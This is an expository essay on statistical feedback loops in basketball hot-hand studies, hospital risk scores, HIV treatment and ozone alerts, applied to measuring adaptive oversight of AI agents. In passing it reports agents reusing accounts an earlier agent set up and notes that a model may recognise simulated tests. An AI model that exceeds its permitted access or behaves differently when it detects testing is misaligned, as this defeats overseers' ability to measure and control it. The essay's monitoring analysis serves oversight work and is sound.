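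Miller and Sanjurjo argue in *A Cold Shower* that game data alone probably cannot establish or rule out a hot hand, because poor controls can hide a real effect or create a false one. They rely instead on controlled shooting experiments, which are a reasonable way to test whether players have hot spells at all, and which suggest that some do. These experiments do not show how much hot spells matter in a game, where the shots vary and minutes pass between them. The evidence from games favours a small average effect, but the small raw correlation does not by itself show that hot spells are weak.

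### A bias in counting what follows a streak

Besides opponents and shot difficulty, a measurement error also led researchers to miss the hot hand. In *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, Miller and Sanjurjo (2018) proved that a common way to measure streaks is biased even when nobody reacts to anything. The bias is easiest to see with three tosses of a fair coin, by calculating for each possible sequence the share of heads among the tosses that come straight after a head.

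| Sequence | Tosses that follow a head | Share that are heads |
|---|---|---|
| HHH | H, H | 1 |
| HHT | H, T | 1/2 |
| HTH | T | 0 |
| HTT | T | 0 |
| THH | H | 1 |
| THT | T | 0 |
| TTH | none | – |
| TTT | none | – |

The coin is fair, but the average of the six shares is 2.5 ÷ 6, or 5/12, because every sequence counts equally. HHH contains two heads that follow a head, yet it has the same weight as HTT, which contains only one tail that follows a head. Pooling the tosses from all six sequences gives eight that follow a head, and exactly half of those are heads.

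The bias generally shrinks as sequences get longer and grows with the length of the streak. Gilovich and colleagues compared players' success rates after streaks in this way. When Miller and Sanjurjo corrected for the bias, the data from the 1985 shooting experiment showed a hot hand after all. In the NBA's three-point contest, where nobody guards the shooter, the correction changes the increase in success rate after three makes in a row from four percentage points to six, according to the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog post *Hey guess what there really is a hot hand* (2015).

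The same bias can make useless oversight look effective. Suppose a monitor watches an AI model more closely after every failed task, and this has no effect at all. An analyst takes each session, calculates the share of failures among the tasks that came straight after a failure, and averages these shares over all sessions that have one. If a session has n tasks and each fails independently with probability p, the expected average is

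p ÷ (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹) − (1 − p) ÷ (n − 1).

For n = 3 and p = 1/2, this gives 5/12, as with the coin. For sessions of 20 tasks with a failure rate of 20%, it gives 16.1%, and the analyst would conclude that closer watching had prevented about a fifth of the failures. The bias is generally greater when a monitor reacts only after a longer streak of failures, as with the rule in Claude Code's auto mode that reacts to three consecutive blocks.

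Pooling the tasks from all sessions removes this bias but can introduce another. If half of the sessions have a failure rate of 10% and half have a rate of 30%, the difficult sessions account for three-quarters of the failures. The pooled failure rate after a failure is then 25%, compared with 20% overall, so the useless monitoring seems to do harm. The same problem exaggerated the free-throw effect before Lantis and Nesson controlled for ability.

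Shuffling deals with both errors. The analyst randomly reorders the successes and failures within each session many times, recalculates the statistic each time, and compares the real figure with the shuffled ones. Each shuffled session contains the same number of failures as the original, so it has the same bias. The comparison can still mislead if the tasks become harder or easier during a session, which is another reason to measure their difficulty.

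### Task difficulty and fixed oversight for AI models

An operator could adjust for the difficulty of tasks as *Heat Check* did for shots. Before the model starts a task, the operator would record features that predict difficulty, such as the type of task, its length and the systems it involves. The analyst would then compare the model's results with the results predicted from those features. The predictions should be based on results from another model, or from a period when the oversight setting stayed constant, rather than on the same model's recent results under adaptive oversight. If the monitor allows hard tasks only when the model is doing well, those recent results will make hard tasks look easier than they are, as may have happened with hard shots in the NBA data.

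Operators also have an advantage over basketball researchers, who cannot tell from camera data whether a player chose to take a long shot or the defender forced it. Operators can log whether a user chose an easier task or the monitor withheld a harder one. If they record these cases separately, an analyst can estimate how the model changed and how the oversight responded to it.

Randomly chosen tasks under a fixed oversight setting could serve the same purpose as free throws, which are taken without a defender. If failures rose on these tasks while the overall rate stayed flat, the adaptive oversight would probably be masking a change in the model. The tasks must resemble the rest of the work, because free throws also differ from field goals in ways unrelated to the defender. The operator may have to run dangerous tasks in a simulated environment, which the model may recognise as a test.

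The equalization argument also applies when several AI agents share one team of reviewers. If the reviewers always move to the agent with the most uncaught violations, the agents' rates will tend to converge, however different their propensities are. In the simplified model above, with five agents, a 10-point rise in one agent's propensity would raise each agent's uncaught rate by only 2 points. An analyst could easily conclude that all five had gotten worse. The analyst could identify the agent that changed by checking how many hours reviewers spend on each one.

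## Hospital risk scores whose warnings change treatment

Many hospitals use risk scores to estimate a patient's chance of an event such as sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. When a score is high, staff often treat the patient, and the treatment can prevent the predicted event. The warning then looks like a false alarm in the records, even though it was correct. To know whether its score still works, a hospital has to separate the patients' risk from the staff's response, much as basketball researchers had to separate a player's form from the defenders' response.

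Clinicians' responses to a warning can have a large effect. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* cites a study of TREWS, a sepsis alert, that followed 6,877 patients with sepsis in five hospitals. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when staff confirmed the alert within three hours. The study did not randomize how staff responded, so other differences between the patients may explain part of the difference in mortality. Clinicians' responses also change over time. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, note that clinicians' use of TREWS depended on their earlier experience with it.

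### The same patients, the same score and fewer events

Suppose a score flags 100 patients, each with a 40% risk of some event if untreated, and treatment halves the risk. If staff treat a share t of these patients, the expected number of events is

100 × 0.4 × (1 − t/2).

As staff come to trust the score, t rises from 25% to 75%, and the expected number of events falls from 35 to 25. The score's positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the event, falls from 35% to 25%, even though neither the score nor the patients have changed.

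| | Untreated risk of flagged patients | Share treated | Expected events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff doubt the score | 40% | 25% | 35 |
| Staff trust the score | 40% | 75% | 25 |
| Staff trust the score, but it now underestimates risk | 56% | 75% | 35 |
| Staff doubt the score, and it now overestimates risk | 29% | 25% | 25 |

The third row shows how growing trust can conceal a real decline. Patients scored at 40% would now have a 56% risk without treatment, but the extra treatment brings the number of events back to 35. In the fourth row, a real decline reduces the number of events to 25, just as growing trust does, so a hospital that attributes every fall to better treatment will miss some real failures.

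If the hospital knows that treatment halves the risk, it can calculate how many events would have occurred without treatment: 25 ÷ (1 − 0.375) = 40. Often it doesn't know this. Some researchers use the gap between predicted and observed events to estimate how well a treatment works. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* (2025) finds that this estimate can be unbiased when the model predicts well for the patients concerned. The score in the third row doesn't predict well, so the gap combines the treatment's effect with the score's error. The score predicts 40 events and 35 occur, so treatment appears to have prevented 5 when it actually prevented 21.

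Retraining the score on such records builds the error into it. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) describes a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. Repeated retraining could settle on a score of 30%. The patient would then get milder treatment than they need, and their true risk would stay at 30%.

### Comparing untreated patients with the same features

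An obvious remedy is to look only at patients who received no treatment beyond standard care, because the warning did not alter their outcomes. Their event rate is 40% in the first two rows of the table (30 of 75, then 10 of 25) and 56% in the third (14 of 25), so the decline is visible.

This works only because staff in the example choose whom to treat at random. Suppose instead that half of the flagged patients have a 60% risk and half a 20% risk, and staff treat the high-risk patients first. When they treat 25 patients, the other 75 have 25 events, a rate of 33%. When they treat 75, only low-risk patients remain untreated, and their rate is 20%. The score again appears to have declined, though only the share treated has changed.

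Feng and colleagues therefore monitor conditional performance, comparing untreated patients who have the same predicted risk and, where necessary, match on other features that influence treatment. If a blood test distinguishes the two halves of the flagged group, the rate among the low-risk patients stays at 20% no matter how many others the staff treat.

The comparison is valid under either of two assumptions. One is that treatment depends only on the recorded features, so treated and untreated patients with the same recorded features would have had the same risk without treatment. Statisticians call this conditional exchangeability. It fails if doctors decide whom to treat partly from signs of illness that nobody records.

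The other assumption allows for such unrecorded reasons but requires the resulting bias to stay constant. Let Y₀ be a patient's outcome without extra treatment and q the predicted risk. Then

E[Y₀ | q] − E[Y₀ | q, untreated] = h(q),

where the bias h can differ between levels of predicted risk but not over time. If the untreated patients' risk is always 7 points below that of all similar patients, a rise from 33% to 49% among the untreated correctly indicates a rise of 16 points, although both levels are too low. This could happen if doctors go on treating some patients for the same unrecorded reasons, while the score only ever adds treatments and never cancels one. When staff treat the sickest first, the assumption fails, because the bias grows from 7 points to 20 as they treat more people.

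### How the CUSUM chart raises an alarm

One patient's outcome is weak evidence of whether a score's performance has declined, so Feng and colleagues add up many small deviations in a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart. They first estimate the chance of the event for each kind of patient, using data from a period when they assume performance was stable. For every later untreated patient, they subtract this chance, p, from the outcome, y (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), and multiply the difference by z, the feature under study. If nothing has changed, these products average about zero.

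Nobody knows in advance when a decline might begin, so the chart considers every possible starting point s and plots the largest total up to the present patient t:

C(t) = maxₛ | Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ)·zᵢ |, summed from i = s to t.

The researchers re-estimate p as patients arrive, always from earlier patients only, so that no outcome affects the benchmark for judging it.

The alarm limit also varies over time. The software simulates many sets of outcomes for the same patients, assuming no change, and sets the limit so that only a chosen share of these sets, such as 10%, crosses it at any point in the monitoring period. A fixed limit would be harder to justify because the mix of untreated patients shifts as the score and doctors' trust in it change, and because the initial estimates are uncertain.

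In the 56% example, with z = 1, each untreated patient adds an average of 0.16 to the total, while chance variation in the total grows as 0.49√n, where n is the number of untreated patients. The accumulated average increase reaches twice the chance variation after about 38 untreated patients, or about 50 flagged patients if staff treat a quarter of them and about 150 if they treat three-quarters. A real chart needs more patients because it involves repeated checks and many possible starting points.

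Feng and colleagues tested the chart in simulations. In one, doctors began to follow an unchanged classifier much more closely after the 200th patient. A chart of the overall error rate raised far too many false alarms, while the conditional chart kept to its 10% target for false alarms. It exceeded that target when the initial period contained few patients. Regular retraining delayed alarms, by a median of 80 patients after a large shift, because the chart takes time to accumulate evidence and retraining partly restores the model's performance in the meantime.

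The researchers also tested a worst case, in which the bias from unrecorded reasons changed just as the score declined, in a direction that hid the decline. The chart's chance of detecting the decline fell by 30%. They consider this case unlikely in a hospital, since doctors would have to know exactly when the score got worse. Adaptive oversight of an AI model comes closer to this case, especially if operators do not log why they tighten oversight.

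The team then applied the chart to records of 2,434 surgical patients in San Francisco. They trained a model on data from January 2018 to May 2019 to predict nausea and vomiting after surgery, and counted patients as treated if they received at least two anti-nausea drugs. Monitoring began in mid-December 2019, with the false-alarm rate set at 20%. The chart raised an alarm in late 2020 and suggested that the shift had started around May, early in the COVID-19 pandemic. When the researchers retrained the model after every ten patients, they detected no shift in its calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and actual event rates.

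This is a useful demonstration on real data, but it doesn't test the feedback problem, because the model was never in use and so couldn't have influenced treatment. The cause of the alarm is also uncertain. Surgical patients were different during the pandemic, and infection may have affected their health, but the department had also changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs. The "untreated" group included people who had received one drug or none. If that mix changed, the chart could have detected new treatment habits instead of a change in the patients' underlying risk.

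### When staff treat almost everyone at high risk

The most serious objection to monitoring untreated patients is that there may be hardly any among those at high risk, where they matter most. Feng and colleagues simulated doctors who ignored the score, doctors who treated patients at a rate equal to their predicted risk, and doctors who over-trusted the score, treating nearly everyone above 50% predicted risk and almost nobody below. Over-trust hardly delayed the alarm when the score's performance declined for low-risk and high-risk patients alike. The delay grew substantially when the decline was concentrated among high-risk patients, because the untreated patients were mostly people for whom the score still worked.

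An accurate score makes the shortage of untreated patients worse because staff have more reason to follow it. Adjusting for recorded features doesn't help if no comparable patient went untreated. In the earlier example, once staff treat every patient with a 60% risk, that risk could rise to 90% and the data on untreated patients wouldn't show it.

*A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (Neher and Wolfson, 2026) estimates what would have happened to every patient without treatment by combining two models, one of outcomes among untreated patients and one of who gets treated. The estimate is sound if either model is correct. An algorithm then searches for groups of patients for whom the score is unusually inaccurate, so users don't have to specify the groups in advance. But the method evaluates a score on a fixed set of records and does not monitor it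 patient by patient. If a group has no untreated members, the estimates for that group depend on extrapolation.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that updating a score requires new data, and that data from patients who received a score but no treatment are not enough. They propose a holdout set, a random group of patients who receive ordinary care and whose scores staff never see. They use the example of a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. The holdout set has to be large enough to produce an accurate new score, but a larger set deprives more women of the current score's benefit. Under simplifying assumptions, the total loss at the best holdout size grows only as N^(2/3) for a population of size N, so a population eight times as large has four times the loss.

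Holdout sets withhold a useful warning from some patients, which is hard to justify to those who then become ill. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) accepts them only where they create no unacceptable risk of harm. It also notes that keeping an outdated score, or retraining on distorted data, harms patients too. If the hospital has not recorded how staff responded to the scores, a holdout set may be the only workable way to update them. Detecting a decline in a score's performance is less demanding than refitting the score, so a hospital could reasonably monitor untreated patients first and create a holdout set when the monitoring chart signals a decline or too few high-risk patients go untreated.

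How large a random comparison must be depends strongly on how staff behave. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose assigning predictions at random to find out whether predictions change outcomes at all. For two groups whose event rates have the sum s and the difference d, they estimate the number of people needed in each as

N = 3.84 × (2s − s²) ÷ (2d²).

In a hypothetical example, patients have a 40% untreated risk, and staff treat only those with a warning. If staff treat three-quarters of those patients, the event rate is 40% without a warning and 25% with one, and the test needs about 75 patients per group. If they treat only a quarter, the rates are 40% and 35%, and the test needs about 720 per group. At these sample sizes, the test would detect the effect only about half the time. Reaching the usual standard of 80% requires roughly twice as many patients.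 Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for cases that need a larger sample than is feasible. Their test can show whether warnings affect outcomes, but it can't show whether the score's performance has declined.

Software that blocks an AI agent's riskiest actions also prevents operators from seeing what those actions would have done. Operators could recover some of these outcomes more safely than hospitals can, by running a random sample of the blocked actions in an isolated copy of the system without exposing real users.

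### Which quantity to monitor

Even a hospital with good data has to decide what counts as a decline in a model's performance. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) examines this choice for a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. After seeing the prediction, the doctor either schedules a follow-up appointment or discharges the patient without one. The researchers simulated three alarm criteria, testing each both when doctors chose the treatment and when treatment was partly random.

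| Alarm criterion | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Average predictive values fall below a threshold | Easy to interpret | Can miss a decline in a small group |
| Predictive values fall in a group named in advance | Finds a decline confined to that group | Needs more initial data and the right groups |
| Predicted risks are too extreme in any group | Detected declines most reliably | Hard to interpret, and can react to errors present from the start |

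They also tried a naive chart that ignored treatment. It was the fastest when the decline affected every patient, but partly for the wrong reason, since the positive predictive value had already dropped when doctors began using the model. In other simulations it was among the slowest. Random treatment helped only when the decline involved the option doctors rarely chose, and it slowed detection when the decline involved the usual option, because fewer patients received it. For this case the researchers favored the third criterion with non-random data, though that requires doctors' choices to depend only on recorded information.

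All three criteria measure how well the model predicts, not how much it helps patients. Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu (2020), in *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models*, analyzed how to interpret standard measures when researchers test an alert on records from before its use. The number of true positives, meaning patients who would have triggered an alert and did have the event, is an upper limit on how many events the alert could prevent. Ranking two models by true positives is safe only if treatment reduces everyone's risk by the same proportion. Otherwise, a model that finds patients beyond help can score as well as one that finds patients treatment would save.

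Schuler and colleagues illustrated this with simulated patients who drift towards a bad outcome that a late intervention cannot prevent. They compared the results from old data with those from a simulated randomized trial.

| Risk that triggers an alert | Alerts followed by the event, old data | True positives, old data | Events prevented in the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 77% | 702 | 606 |
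| 40% | 80% | 348 | 74 |
| 60% | 72% | 98 | 0 |
| 80% | 62% | 13 | 27 |

The alert set at 40% was right slightly more often than the one set at 20%, but it prevented about an eighth as many events, probably because many of its warnings came too late. The 27 events in the last row exceed the supposed limit of 13 only because both figures are estimates subject to chance.

Scores that update every hour add another difficulty, because a real alert would change what happens to the patient afterwards, and so change the later predictions. Schuler and colleagues therefore object to pooling predictions and recommend counting only each patient's first alert. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of counting in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. They studied a widely used sepsis model in 31,951 hospital stays, using the AUC,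 the chance that the model ranks a case with the event above a case without it. The AUC was 0.86 when they took each patient's highest score before sepsis began, and 0.62 when they judged every prediction separately. They suspect that the usual patient-level method overstates performance. The patient-level figure better measures whether the model would ever have flagged a patient, while the prediction-level figure is closer to what a nurse needs to know when a particular alert appears.

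van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, go further and reject accuracy as the main thing to monitor. They imagine a hospital that reserves radiotherapy for the cancer patients with the longest predicted survival. Fast-growing tumors shorten survival but respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the people it would help. Those patients die sooner, as predicted, and the model still separates long from short survival well. When a hospital instead treats high-risk patients effectively, their outcomes move closer to everyone else's and the model seems to get worse. The researchers also prove, for a simple setting, that a model with good calibration both before and after deployment has not changed outcomes, and they call such a model useless for decisions. That is a little too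 strong, since a model could spare patients an ineffective treatment and its side effects without changing how long they live.

That argument is a good reason not to treat a score's accuracy as evidence that it benefits patients, but a hospital still needs to know whether the score's predictions are correct. It can check them by estimating the risk patients would face without extra treatment. To check whether using the score helps, it can compare the outcomes of patients treated with and without it, ideally assigned at random.

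Regulators have so far left most of this choice to hospitals and developers. According to Okunola's *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, American and European authorities stress continuous monitoring but do not specify how to detect a decline. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI medical devices in actual use, even though four of the six researchers behind the 2022 CUSUM method worked there. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025), a proposal from outside government, calls for formal tests with stated error rates but leaves the causes of a decline to future work. A hospital that followed it could detect the fall from 35 events to 25 with high statistical confidence and still not know whether to repair the score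 or leave it alone.

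## HIV drugs and ozone alerts: exposure that depends on health or risk

Doctors treating a long illness make many decisions, and each can depend on how the patient did after the earlier ones. In the late 1980s, doctors gave zidovudine, the first drug approved against HIV, mostly to men whose disease had advanced, so the men who took it died at a higher rate than those who did not. Economists call such an exposure endogenous, because a person's chance of receiving it depends on their own condition. Tight oversight of AI agents is also endogenous if operators impose it mainly on agents that have recently caused trouble.

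### How a helpful drug came to look deadly

In *Marginal Structural Models to Estimate the Causal Effect of Zidovudine*, Hernán, Brumback and Robins (2000) used data from the Multicenter AIDS Cohort Study to estimate how zidovudine, an HIV drug, affected survival. The study enrolled 5,622 homosexual and bisexual men in the United States and asked them to return for tests every six months. The researchers analyzed 2,178 men who were HIV-positive but at first had no AIDS-defining illness and took no antiretroviral drugs. By the end of follow-up, which lasted a median of 69 months, 1,296 had started zidovudine and 750 had died.

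The researchers compared the death rate of men on the drug with that of men off it. A ratio above 1 means men on the drug died at a higher rate.

| What the comparison adjusts for | Mortality ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.6 | 3.0–4.3 |
| Health at the start | 2.3 | 1.9–2.8 |
| Health at the start and since, by ordinary regression | 0.4 | 0.3–0.5 |
| Health at the start and since, by weighting | 0.7 | 0.6–1.0 |

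Without adjustment, zidovudine seems to more than triple the death rate. Adjusting for each man's health at the start removes only part of this error, because doctors prescribed the drug in response to later test results. An important one was the CD4 count, a measure of the white blood cells that HIV destroys. A man whose count fell in his third year became more likely to start zidovudine and more likely to die, and his count at the start doesn't show that fall.

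Ordinary regression deals with this by comparing men with the same current test results. It gave a ratio of 0.4, but Hernán and colleagues warn that this figure does not measure the drug's effect, because zidovudine also changes the test results. If the drug keeps a man alive by raising his CD4 count, comparing him with an untreated man who has the same count leaves out that benefit.

The adjustment can also make zidovudine look protective even if it does nothing. The drug can cause anemia, so a treated man may have a low red blood cell count because of the drug, while an untreated man with the same count is more likely to have failing bone marrow and therefore more likely to die. This bias may be why the ratio of 0.4 is lower than the weighted one.

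The analyst therefore needs the later test results to correct for doctors' choices, but can't simply add them to a regression. Weighting uses them only to estimate how likely each man was to get the drug. The resulting ratio of 0.7 suggests that zidovudine reduced the death rate by about 30%, though the upper end of the interval, 0.96 before rounding, is close to 1, which would mean no effect. *Antiretroviral Therapy and Mortality in Rural South Africa* cites controlled trials in which fewer people died when they started HIV treatment immediately than when they started later. These trials support the finding that treatment reduces deaths, but not the 30% estimate, because they tested newer drug combinations.

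### Weighting a log of 1,000 agents

Inverse-probability weighting weights each observation by the inverse of its probability of receiving the setting it did. For example, an operator runs 1,000 AI agents, and a filter flagged 500 of them last week. This week the operator tightens oversight for 80% of the flagged agents and 20% of the others. Under loose oversight, a flagged agent has a 20% chance of causing an incident and an unflagged agent has a 4% chance. Tight oversight halves both chances.

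| Agents | Number | Incidents | Chance of this setting | Weight | Weighted number | Weighted incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, tight | 400 | 40 | 80% | 1.25 | 500 | 50 |
| Unflagged, tight | 100 | 2 | 20% | 5 | 500 | 10 |
| Flagged, loose | 100 | 20 | 20% | 5 | 500 | 100 |
| Unflagged, loose | 400 | 16 | 80% | 1.25 | 500 | 20 |

The raw incident rate is (40 + 2) ÷ 500 = 8.4% under tight oversight and (20 + 16) ÷ 500 = 7.2% under loose oversight. Tight oversight looks harmful, as zidovudine did, because most of the agents under it were risky to begin with.

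The weights remove this imbalance. Only one flagged agent in five stayed under loose oversight, so each of those 100 agents counts five times and together they represent all 500. After weighting, each setting has 500 flagged and 500 unflagged agents. The weighted rates are

- tight oversight: (50 + 10) ÷ 1,000 = 6%
- loose oversight: (100 + 20) ÷ 1,000 = 12%

The log contains 40 + 2 + 20 + 16 = 78 incidents, a recorded rate of 7.8%. If the operator had never tightened oversight, the expected rate would have been 12%, so the recorded rate understates by about a third how often these agents cause incidents under loose oversight.

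For a single week, the analyst can get the same 6% and 12% without weights by comparing the two settings separately among flagged and unflagged agents, then averaging the results. Weights become necessary when oversight in one week affects which agents are flagged before the next.

### Feedback in the second week

Suppose that reviewers who watch an agent closely also correct its faulty standing instructions, which halves its chance of being flagged the next time. An agent with a previous flag has a 60% chance of a new one after a week of loose oversight and a 30% chance after a week of tight oversight. For an agent without a previous flag, the chances are 20% and 10%. The filter then flags 120 + 60 + 10 + 80 = 270 agents before the second week, down from 500. The operator again tightens oversight for 80% of flagged agents and 20% of the rest, and an agent's risk depends on its latest flag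 as before.

Estimating the effect of two weeks of tight oversight requires comparing agents that had the same setting in both weeks. Each agent's weight is now the product of its two weekly weights. For example, an agent with two flags and two weeks of tight oversight gets a weight of 1/0.8 × 1/0.8 = 1.56. The incident counts are expected values for the second week, so some are fractions.

| Oversight in both weeks | First flag | Second flag | Agents | Incidents | Weight | Weighted agents | Weighted incidents |
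|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight | Yes | Yes | 96 | 9.6 | 1.56 | 150 | 15 |
| Tight | Yes | No | 56 | 1.12 | 6.25 | 350 | 7 |
| Tight | No | Yes | 8 | 0.8 | 6.25 | 50 | 5 |
| Tight | No | No | 18 | 0.36 | 25 | 450 | 9 |
| Loose | Yes | Yes | 12 | 2.4 | 25 | 300 | 60 |
| Loose | Yes | No | 32 | 1.28 | 6.25 | 200 | 8 |
| Loose | No | Yes | 16 | 3.2 | 6.25 | 100 | 20 |
| Loose | No | No | 256 | 10.24 | 1.56 | 400 | 16 |

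Without weights, the incident rate is 11.88 ÷ 178 = 6.7% after two weeks of tight oversight and 17.12 ÷ 316 = 5.4% after two weeks of loose oversight, so tight oversight again looks harmful. Comparing agents with the same latest flag shows that tight oversight in the second week halves the risk, but wrongly suggests that oversight in the first week made no difference. This comparison misses the agents that avoided a second flag because reviewers had corrected their instructions.

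The weighted rates are 36 ÷ 1,000 = 3.6% and 104 ÷ 1,000 = 10.4%, so two weeks of tight oversight reduce the second week's incidents by about 65%, rather than half. The recorded rate across all 1,000 agents in the second week is 5.9%.

In a real log, comparing agents with the same latest flag could also produce a bias like the one from bone marrow. An agent that gets a second flag despite close review may have a more serious hidden fault than one that gets a second flag under loose oversight. Tightening oversight earlier would then appear to increase the risk among agents with a second flag.

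### Weights over many months

Hernán and colleagues applied the same multiplication to monthly records. They estimated each man's chance of starting zidovudine in a given month from his latest blood counts, symptoms and any AIDS-defining illness. For simplicity, they assumed that nobody who started the drug stopped taking it. They then multiplied the chances over each man's treatment history and used a second set of weights to correct for men who dropped out of the study.

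Such products can become very small. After two years, the estimated chance of a man's own treatment history ranged from 0.939 to 0.002, so simple weights would range from about 1 to 500. One man with an unusual history could then count as much as hundreds of others. The researchers reduced this problem with stabilized weights, which multiply the following ratio over all months so far:

chance of this month's treatment, given earlier treatment and health at the start ÷ chance of this month's treatment, given those and all later test results.

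For treatment histories at two years, the stabilized weights ranged from 0.14 to 6.67. With these weights, the final comparison must also adjust for health at the start, which is safe because later treatment could not have changed it. The mortality ratio was 0.74 with stabilization and 0.76 without, but the confidence interval was 30% wider without it.

The method is best suited to comparing fixed plans, such as always taking a drug and never taking it. Hernán and colleagues note that it is much less useful for plans that respond to the patient's condition, as most actual treatment does. An operator has the same difficulty when choosing whether to tighten oversight after one flag or after three. The figures of 3.6% and 10.4% are for constantly tight and constantly loose oversight, so they don't show which flag rule works better.

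### What the weights assume

The calculation is valid only if the log contains every reason for tightening oversight that also predicts incidents, every kind of agent has some chance of getting each setting, and one agent's setting does not affect another agent. The estimated probabilities of each setting must also be correct. An operator whose software chooses the setting can ensure this by recording the probability it used, whereas researchers studying doctors had to estimate it.

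Agents affect one another when they share reviewers. If closer review of flagged agents leaves less time for the others, those others are watched less closely than they would be if no agent were under tight oversight. The weighted rate of 12% would then be the wrong prediction for the whole group. Agents can also pass on the means of misbehaving, as in UK AISI's July incident, when later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had set up. Treating each team of agents as one observation avoids some of these effects but leaves fewer observations.

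Weighting also can't recover incidents that nobody noticed. Suppose reviewers under tight oversight see every incident and those under loose oversight see half. The log then contains 10 incidents among flagged agents under loose oversight and 8 among unflagged ones. The weighted loose rate is (10 × 5 + 8 × 1.25) ÷ 1,000 = 6%, the same as the tight rate, so tightening appears to have no effect. Correcting this would require a later audit that checks all agents in the same way.

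A strict rule makes the weighting impossible. If the operator tightens oversight for all 500 flagged agents, none of them shows what would have happened under loose oversight, and their weight would be 1 ÷ 0. Software that doesn't check for this would still report a rate of 4% for loose oversight, because it would use only the 400 unflagged agents under loose oversight and count them as 500 with 20 incidents. It would correctly report 6% for tight oversight. From the log, the rate if all agents were under loose oversight could be anything from 2%, if no flagged agent would have caused an incident, to 52%, if all of them would have. Hernán and colleagues advise against using the method in this situation, which they say occurs in studies of occupational hazards and cancer screening.

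A very small chance of loose oversight is nearly as bad as none. Suppose an update raises every risk by a quarter, so that under loose oversight the risk is 25% for flagged agents and 5% for unflagged ones. The operator responds by tightening oversight for 98% of flagged and 86% of unflagged agents. The recorded rate stays at exactly 7.8%, although the rate without tightening has risen from 12% to 15%. Weighting would show the rise on average, but only 10 flagged agents remain under loose oversight, and each counts as 50. The standard error of the weighted rate grows from about 2 percentage points to about 7, so one week's data could not reliably reveal the 3-point rise.

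### When reviewers act on impressions

Operators can check from the log whether some flagged agents stayed under loose oversight, but not whether it contains all of the reviewers' reasons. Hernán and colleagues say the same about their own data, and admit that the assumption that all the reasons were recorded would never be exactly true in practice.

Suppose the 500 flagged agents consist of 250 with a 30% risk and 250 with a 10% risk, which still averages 20%. Reviewers sense the difference but don't record it. They tighten oversight for 96% of the riskier agents and 64% of the safer ones, so the overall share is still 80%. This leaves 100 flagged agents under loose oversight, and only 10 of them are from the riskier group. Those 100 have 12 incidents instead of 20, while the 400 under tight oversight have 44 instead of 40.

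An analyst who knows only about the flags would use the same weights as before and get (12 × 5 + 16 × 1.25) ÷ 1,000 = 8% for loose oversight and (44 × 1.25 + 2 × 5) ÷ 1,000 = 6.5% for tight oversight. The correct figures are still 12% and 6%. The estimated benefit of tightening is therefore 1.5 points instead of 6, and the estimated rate without tightening is barely above the recorded rate, now 7.4%. Users who watch a coding agent more or less closely depending on their impressions of it would create the same error.

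### Smog alerts and people who stay indoors

Economists face this problem when they study air pollution. Monitoring stations measure the ozone outside, but nobody keeps a complete record of who goes indoors to avoid it. If people protect themselves more when ozone is high, comparing ozone levels with hospital admissions understates the harm ozone does to someone who breathes it.

In *Information, Avoidance Behavior, and Health*, Neidell (2008) first tested whether people in Southern California reacted to smog alerts. The authorities issued an alert for the next day when forecast ozone reached 0.20 parts per million. A fixed cutoff like this would make weighting impossible, but it allows a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above the cutoff with cases just below it. *Antiretroviral Therapy and Mortality in Rural South Africa* presents this design as an alternative to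 weighting for estimating the effect of HIV treatment.

The comparison is fair if days on either side of the cutoff are otherwise alike. Poor forecasts helped make them alike. Fewer than 20% of the 104 alerts covering the Los Angeles Zoo proved correct, and ozone exceeded the limit on 35 days without an alert. Temperature, humidity and carbon monoxide also changed smoothly across the cutoff. Zoo attendance was 12% to 15% lower on alert days, and 19% to 24% lower among children and older visitors. Attendance at baseball games, which mostly took place in the evening when ozone is lower, did not change significantly.

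Neidell then estimated how ozone affected hospital admissions for asthma. When he did not account for alerts and forecasts, an increase of 0.01 parts per million in the five-day average raised admissions among people aged 5 to 19 by 1.09%. When he let the effect of ozone vary with that information, the increase was 2.88%. The estimate for people aged 65 and over rose by 40%, to 2.66%, while the estimate for other adults hardly changed from about 2.1%.

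The pattern in the children's data resembles the flat record of a well-supervised model. Across all days, admissions almost stopped rising once ozone passed about 0.1 parts per million, but on days without alerts they kept rising. A regulator who looked only at the data for all days could wrongly conclude that further increases in ozone were harmless. Neidell's estimate of the savings in children's asthma bills from an ozone reduction of 0.01 parts per million rises from about $158,000 to about $418,000 per alert season when it accounts for avoidance.

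These estimates still cover only part of what people do to avoid ozone. Attendance at a zoo and an observatory doesn't show how long people spent outdoors elsewhere, and some people who haven't heard a forecast may go inside because they see haze or start coughing. If so, even the larger figures may understate the harm from ozone.

The same alert can also produce different amounts of avoidance. In *Days of Haze*, Graff Zivin and Neidell found that when authorities issued alerts on two successive days, the response had largely disappeared by the second. People can easily stay in for one day, but they become less willing to keep postponing their plans. A short break from alerts restored the response. Reviewers who must watch an AI agent closely for several days may similarly relax while their oversight is still logged as "tight". Recording how many actions they checked would give the analyst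 a better measure of oversight than the label.

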